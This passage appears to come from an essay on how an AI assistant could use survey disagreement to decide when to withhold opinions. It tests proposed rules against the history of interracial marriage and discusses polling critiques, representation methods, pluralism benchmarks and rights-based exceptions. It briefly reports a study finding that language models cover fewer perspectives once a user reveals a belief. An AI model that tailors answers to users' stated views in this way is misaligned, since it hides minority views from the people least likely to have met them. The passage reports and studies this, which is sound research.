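The rule would have treated the question of interracial marriage as settled, then as contested for about forty years, then as settled again with the majority on the other side. With a threshold of 0.7, it would still have treated the question as settled in 1968, a year after the Supreme Court struck down all state laws against such marriages in Loving v. Virginia.

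Comparing racial groups would have helped in 1968, when 56% of non-white adults approved and 17% of white adults did. A second test based on either the 39-point gap or the groups' opposite majorities would have classified the question as contested.

It is less clear that the comparison would have helped in 1958, because Gallup could not report reliable figures by race until ten years later. Black Americans were about a tenth of the population, so if the poll included them in proportion, the overall result means that at most about 40% of them approved, even if no white person did. A test for opposite majorities would therefore have missed the question. A test based on the size of the gap might have missed it too, since the gap could have been anywhere from nothing to 40 points. For example, if 2% of white people and about 22% of Black people approved, the 20-point gap would have fallen below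 a 30-point threshold.

Comparing the parties would not have helped, because two parties of equal size that average 4% approval can differ by at most 8 points.

Finding a racial gap also takes deliberate effort, because sampling error is large for small groups. Gallup's main sample in 2011 included only 88 Black respondents, so Gallup re-interviewed 288 more from earlier polls to get a margin of error of 6 points for the group. A developer would have to suspect that race mattered to a question before paying for extra interviews.

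Gallup found that approval rose mostly because people changed their minds, and less because younger people replaced older ones who died. Between 1991 and 2011, approval rose by at least 30 points within each generation. An assistant that repeated the majority's view to anyone who asked might have made people a little less likely to change their minds. The effect of any one conversation would probably have been small, as the earlier estimates of persuasion suggest, but it would have worked against the people with the least support.

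### Agreement doesn't tell an assistant what to say

Under the rule, an assistant should withhold its opinion when disagreement is high, but this doesn't mean it should state the majority's opinion when disagreement is low. Low disagreement removes one reason for silence, which is that the assistant would contradict many of its users. It doesn't show that the majority is right or that the assistant should offer any opinion.

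Under the basic rule, an assistant may give an opinion on a settled question even if most people reject that opinion. In 1958, it could have told a couple like the Lovings that there was nothing wrong with their marriage. Earlier sections suggested a more cautious version that allows only opinions shared by a large majority. While that version stops an assistant from lecturing a whole country, in 1958 it would have done harm by letting the assistant condemn the marriage but not defend it.

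A better version of the rule would require both a large majority and a case for the opinion that holds up without any mention of its popularity. Someone should check that case before the assistant states the opinion. The case for preserving national parks would pass easily. The case against the Lovings' marriage would fail because it rested largely on custom and false beliefs about race, so the assistant would withhold its opinion.

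This gives the company some discretion back, but the company can only use it to make the assistant withhold more opinions, not to take a side on a contested question. It could still approve the popular opinions its staff share and find fault with the others, so it should publish both the opinions that pass the check and those that fail.

The reviewers doing the check would also live in the same society as everyone else, so a reviewer in 1958 might well have found the case against the marriage convincing. The safest response is for the assistant to withhold its own opinion on moral questions by default, even settled ones, while still reporting what people think. In 1958, it could have truthfully said "Most Americans disapprove of such marriages" without endorsing that view.

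### Questions that surveys leave out

Surveys also shape an issue before anyone answers, because someone has to choose the questions. In *Public Opinion Does Not Exist* (1973), the French sociologist Pierre Bourdieu challenged three assumptions behind opinion polls: that everyone can have an opinion, that all opinions have the same value, and that people agree on which questions are worth asking.

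Bourdieu drew his evidence for the last objection from the files of French polling institutes. The institutes had asked fewer than 20 questions about education between 1960 and 1963, but more than 200 after the student protests of May 1968. Pollsters often asked whether politics should be introduced into secondary schools, but hardly ever whether the curriculum or teaching methods should change. Bourdieu concluded that pollsters took up education once it had become a problem for people in power, and asked about the parts that worried those people.

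A developer who fills a question bank from existing surveys will inherit these choices. But an assistant also receives questions from millions of people, which Bourdieu's pollsters did not. If the developer commissions surveys on what users ask about, parents who ask about teaching methods can get that subject into the bank. News coverage and politicians would still influence what people ask, and people who don't use the assistant couldn't add subjects this way, but the bank would reflect a much wider range of interests than those of whoever pays for polls.

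Bourdieu also argued that people often answer a different question from the one the pollster had in mind. Someone in Virginia in 1958 might have disapproved of a marriage between a Black person and a white person because they thought it was wrong, or because it could get the couple arrested. Either way, their answer would count towards the same near-consensus. Follow-up questions about people's reasons would help separate the two groups.

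Non-answers can also hide disagreement with the majority. In the French polls, women left questions unanswered more often than men, and the difference grew as the questions became more political. Suppose 90% of men and 60% of women answer a question, and 80% of the men who answer say yes, compared with 30% of the women. If people who don't answer are counted as conflicting with nobody, contention is 0.54. If women answered as often as men and divided in the same way, it would be 0.80. The women's non-answers lower the measured disagreement, even though most women who answer disagree with the majority. A developer could guard against this by publishing each group's rate of non-answers and treating a large difference as a reason not to class the question as settled.

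Bourdieu thought polls could be useful to social science if researchers took precautions, and he did not want to abolish them. The title's claim is about using a percentage to represent a struggle between groups with unequal power. "60% of the French are in favour" suggests a single public with an average opinion, which a politician can cite as support. A list of settled questions could be used the same way, especially if it carried the name of a trusted AI company.

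Some disputes never come up in polls or parliamentary debates. Since the early 1960s, political scientists have used "nondecision-making" to describe a kind of power that limits decisions to "safe" issues. Suppose a town depends on one factory, and no politician or newspaper dares to mention its smoke. Researchers who study only the council's decisions will find no conflict over the smoke and may conclude that nobody minds it. A survey might give the same result, because people who have never heard anyone propose a limit on the smoke may say that things are fine.

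This is a serious problem for a measure of disagreement, because the number can be the same whether people agree after a long argument or because they never had one. Parliamentary votes are otherwise a good way to find missing questions, but they would miss this one too. Surveys with briefings, like those described earlier, could reveal the difference. If 90% of people approve of the status quo without a briefing but only 65% do with one, the first figure is a poor reason to let the assistant endorse the status quo. To limit the cost, a developer could use briefings only for questions on which the assistant is about to take the majority's side.

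### Does neutrality protect the status quo?

Rystrøm makes a broader objection, drawing on data feminism, a movement that studies unjust uses of power in data science. On this view, the idea of neutrality depends on a consensus outside politics, but in practice the supposed consensus is the dominant group's view. An AI system trained on many people's judgments will amplify that view because minorities supply too little of the data to offset it. Calling the result "neutral" or "objective" then makes it harder for those minorities to object.

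Rystrøm's own results support only part of this. Delphi, the model in the audit, leaned towards the Democrats, perhaps because the workers who supplied its training data were disproportionately young and female. This result shows how a system can present one group's views as common sense, but the group was not the national majority.

The objection is strongest against an assistant that states popular opinions as settled. It is weaker against withholding, because the rule responds to disagreement instead of assuming a consensus. But the rule can only detect disagreement among people who were surveyed. Ordinary opinion polls leave out children, for example, although many questions about schools and families affect them most. Rystrøm recommends that developers state the biases they expect instead of claiming neutrality. For this rule, that would mean listing the groups the surveys missed beside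 the results.

A related criticism applies even when everyone has been heard. Stray and colleagues cite the legal scholar Catharine MacKinnon's argument that treating unequal groups the same way reproduces the status quo. Their standard of equal approval is open to this criticism because it gives both sides the same weight regardless of their power. They accept that real conflicts often involve large differences in power, and offer three replies.

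One reply is that less powerful groups are often minorities, and equal approval favours the smaller side. If 10% of people are on one side and 90% on the other, each person on the smaller side has nine times as much influence on the result. This reply works when the weaker group is the smaller one, but it fails when a minority holds power. Under apartheid, fewer than one in five South Africans were white, and a standard of equal approval would have given their view of the system as much weight as everyone else's combined. The reply also assumes that the minority's view has been accepted as a side. In 1958, with 4% approval, it probably wouldn't have been.

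They also reply that favouring one side, even the weaker one, would drive the other side away from the shared source of information that they want AI to provide. Without such a source, they argue, every other dispute becomes harder to resolve. This is plausible for arguments about taxes, but people can also leave because an assistant is balanced. If the assistant presents someone's marriage as an issue with two sides, that person has little reason to keep using it. The study didn't follow people long enough to show who leaves.

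Finally, Stray and colleagues point out that people often disagree about which side has more power, so they start by treating the sides symmetrically to avoid an endless argument. That seems right for abortion or immigration, where activists on both sides often describe themselves as the ones under attack. It is unconvincing where the law openly ranks people. When Virginia sent police into the Lovings' bedroom to enforce its ban on interracial marriage, it was obvious who was at a disadvantage.

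Together, these replies make equal treatment a reasonable default for most political questions. Stray and colleagues don't claim more than that, and they allow that counting one side's approval more heavily may sometimes be productive. The replies don't settle how a small group's view comes to count as a side at all, or what to do when the question is whether a group should have the same rights as everyone else.

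### Letting people add their own views

Survey organisers can bring in missing views by letting participants write statements for others to vote on, as Polis does. A group can then raise something the organisers hadn't thought of. But with hundreds of statements, someone has to decide which ones an assistant should present, and the usual ways of deciding can remove minority views again.

Suppose 100 people vote and the developer wants five statements. Sixty people approve of six versions of the same idea, and the other 40 approve only of a seventh statement. The five most popular statements are all versions of the first idea, so 40 people approve of nothing on the list. A rule called justified representation prevents this. If n people vote on a list of k statements, the rule requires that, in every group of at least n/k people who all approve of some statement, at least one member approves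 of something on the final list. Here n/k is 20, so the rule applies to the group of 40, and the list must include the seventh statement because they approve of no other.

Hafid, Berriche and Cointet (2026), in *Algorithmic Approaches to Opinion Selection for Online Deliberation*, compared selection methods using Americans' statements about protests. They counted people as unrepresented if they approved of none of the selected statements. On the two most divisive questions, choosing the most popular statements was no better than choosing at random, and sometimes worse. Methods based on justified representation left far fewer people unrepresented when very few statements were selected. Choosing statements that appealed across political groups gave results in between.

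This finding comes from only two questions, and the researchers had to estimate most of the votes because nobody had voted on everything. However, they found the same pattern in data from a British online citizens' assembly where the votes were complete. The results suggest that a developer should not use the group-aware consensus score described earlier to decide which views count as sides of an issue. The score is good at finding rules that everyone can accept, but it ranks a view low when another group rejects it.

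### A guaranteed place for large enough groups

The method that Stray and colleagues suggest for choosing the sides of an issue relies on a similar guarantee. In *Proportionally Representative Clustering*, Aziz, Lee and colleagues (2023) place people on a map where those with similar views are close together, then choose k positions to represent all n of them. They guarantee that for any group of at least ℓ × n/k people, where ℓ is a whole number, if no two members are more than a distance y apart, at least ℓ of the chosen positions lie within y of some member.

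Suppose 1,000 people answer ten yes-or-no questions about drug policy, and the distance between two people is the number of questions they answer differently. A developer wants four positions, so n/k is 250. For simplicity, everyone within a group gives identical answers.

| Group | People | Guaranteed positions |
|---|---|---|
| A | 520 | 2 |
| B | 260 | 1 |
| C | 140 | 0 |
| D | 80 | 0 |

The method of Aziz and colleagues gives each person one unit of weight and draws a circle around every position. It widens the circles until the people inside one of them hold at least 250 units, then selects the position at its centre and removes 250 units from those people. Group A has enough weight for two positions, with 20 units left over. Group B has enough for one, with 10 left over. Adding the 220 units held by C and D leaves exactly 250 for the fourth position, so the circles must widen until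 one of them includes everybody who has any weight left. The position at its centre belongs to a real person, but not necessarily to anyone in C or D.

Proportional seats suit a jury or a committee, which Aziz and colleagues have in mind, but they suit a balanced answer less well because it would repeat Group A's view. A simple change would be to include each distinct view once and give the freed seats to the next largest groups. All four groups in this example would then appear.

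The guarantee is still better than that of ordinary clustering. K-means, which Young and colleagues used to divide Americans into two camps, chooses positions that keep the squared distances between people and their group's centre small, so it can place most of the positions among people who are widely scattered. Aziz and colleagues give an example with three groups of equal size, two compact and close together and the third far away and spread out. With three positions to choose, k-means puts two in the scattered group and one between the compact groups, where it may represent neither. The method Aziz and colleagues propose has to give each group a position.

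The guarantee is weak for people who share a grievance but little else. If 250 people differ from one another on up to six of the ten questions, the method only has to choose a position within six answers of one of them, and almost any position meets that condition. An organised group can also gain by misreporting its views. Aziz and colleagues prove that no method with their guarantee can rule this out when the positions must come from a fixed list, even when there are only two positions to choose.

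Small groups remain the main problem. In 1958, 4% of Americans approved of marriage between Black and white people. An answer would have needed 25 positions to be sure of including their view, and hardly anyone would read an answer that long.

A developer could deal with some of these cases by including the view of the people the question is about. If a user asks whether members of a religious minority should be allowed to wear religious dress at work, the answer would include the most common view within that minority, however small the group. In 1968, the answer to a question about interracial marriage would have included approval, because 56% of non-white Americans approved of it. This approach requires extra interviews and some judgment about whom a question concerns, though the wording of the question often makes that clear.

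### Counting how many views an answer includes

A developer also needs to know whether the people behind each view recognise it in the assistant's answer. Poole-Dayan, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Overton Pluralism in LLMs*, measure this. The name refers to the Overton window, the range of opinions that people treat as reasonable in public debate. Their score for an answer is

coverage = number of viewpoints represented / number of viewpoints found

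The researchers recruited 1,208 Americans and asked each one three questions from a set of 60. Participants wrote their own view, voted on at least ten statements by other people and rated how well answers from eight models represented them. The researchers then grouped people by their votes. A viewpoint counted as represented if the people who held it rated the answer at least 4 out of 5 on average.

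The researchers found six viewpoints on gun control. About 61% of participants wanted stricter laws, and about 5% held a mixed view that accepted some regulation while affirming the right to own guns. An answer that represented only these two viewpoints would score 2/6, or 0.33. The same answer would score about 0.66 on the researchers' weighted score, which counts each viewpoint by its number of supporters.

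The unweighted score protects minorities better, because a company that trained its assistant to raise the weighted score could do well by repeating the most popular view. An answer that represented only the majority would get 0.17 on the unweighted score and 0.61 on the weighted one. An answer that represented everyone except the majority would get 0.83 and 0.39.

The eight models averaged 0.39 on the unweighted score and 0.48 on the weighted one. Hypothetical answers that satisfied only the largest group on every question would have got 0.52 on the weighted score, and only DeepSeek V3 beat that. These models, all from early 2025 or before, often failed to satisfy even the majority, so they were not simply repeating its view. Combining the best of all eight models still left almost a third of the viewpoints unrepresented.

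The results for small groups are uncertain because only about 60 people answered each question, so a viewpoint held by 5% of them rests on about three people's ratings. The benchmark also can't recover a view that society has suppressed. It counts an answer as reasonable if the evidence for it is suggestive but inconclusive, or if a significant part of the population agrees with it. Approval of the Lovings' marriage might have failed the second test in 1958.

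Stray and colleagues object instead that the score can only rise as an answer includes more views, and that it doesn't account for readers who get tired of a long answer or dislike seeing their opponents' case. Poole-Dayan and colleagues found some tension of this kind. Models that represented more viewpoints tended to seem more politically slanted to people in an earlier study (correlation −0.41 between pluralism and perceived neutrality). The comparison covered only seven models, so chance could easily have produced this correlation.

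Coverage can also depend on who is asking. *Evaluating Language Model Pluralism through In-the-wild Crowd Discussions* (2026) breaks people's written opinions into separate claims and checks how many of them a model's answer includes. Models covered fewer perspectives once a user had revealed a belief. Most users hold the majority view on a lopsided question, so this could hide minority views from the people least likely to have encountered them. Tests of whether answers are balanced should include users who state their beliefs.

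### Exceptions for basic rights

None of these methods would have reliably protected the Lovings. Once the question of whether Black and white people should marry became contested, the rule would have had an assistant give both sides until about 2011. A developer who finds that unacceptable needs exceptions that don't depend on surveys.

Under a weak exception, the assistant would never endorse denying a group its basic rights, however many people favoured doing so. Under a strong exception, it would also say that the group should have those rights. The weak form needs less agreement because it only requires the assistant to stay silent, and it would have prevented the worst outcome in 1958. Under the strong form, the assistant would also have told the Lovings that the law should recognise their marriage, instead of giving them a balanced answer.

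The list could come from national law, but its exceptions would then protect people only where the law already does. In 1958, Virginia's law put the Lovings in danger. Rystrøm discusses a proposal by Hannah Rose Kirk and colleagues that has three layers: fixed restrictions based on national regulation, such as a ban on hate speech, then choices by the company that provides the application, then users' own preferences. This would let countries with different laws set different limits.

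International agreements would have done better in this case. The United Nations adopted the Universal Declaration of Human Rights in 1948, ten years before Gallup's first poll on interracial marriage. Article 16 gives adults the right to marry "without any limitation due to race, nationality or religion". No country voted against the declaration, though eight abstained, including South Africa. A developer who used the declaration in 1958 would have reached the answer that most Americans accepted only decades later.

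The declaration can't settle everything that people describe as a right. It doesn't mention sexual orientation, so same-sex marriage would remain under the survey rule. In the debates over abortion and affirmative action, both sides appeal to basic rights. If the exceptions were broad principles such as "equality", a company could use them to justify taking almost any side. The exceptions should instead be specific statements, such as "the law should not stop people from marrying because of their race".

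The company should not write the list alone, because that would restore the power the survey rule was meant to limit. It could invite an outside body with members from several regions and legal traditions to choose statements from agreements that most countries have accepted. The body would publish its reasons, and adding an exception would require much more than a simple majority of its members.

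Even a careful list would reflect its time. The people writing it would include the injustices they could see, but might leave out one that later generations find just as obvious. Strict requirements for new exceptions make this worse, because they keep out good additions along with bad ones. This is a reason to keep the weak form broad and the strong form short, and to have the assistant withhold its opinion more often than the survey results alone would require.
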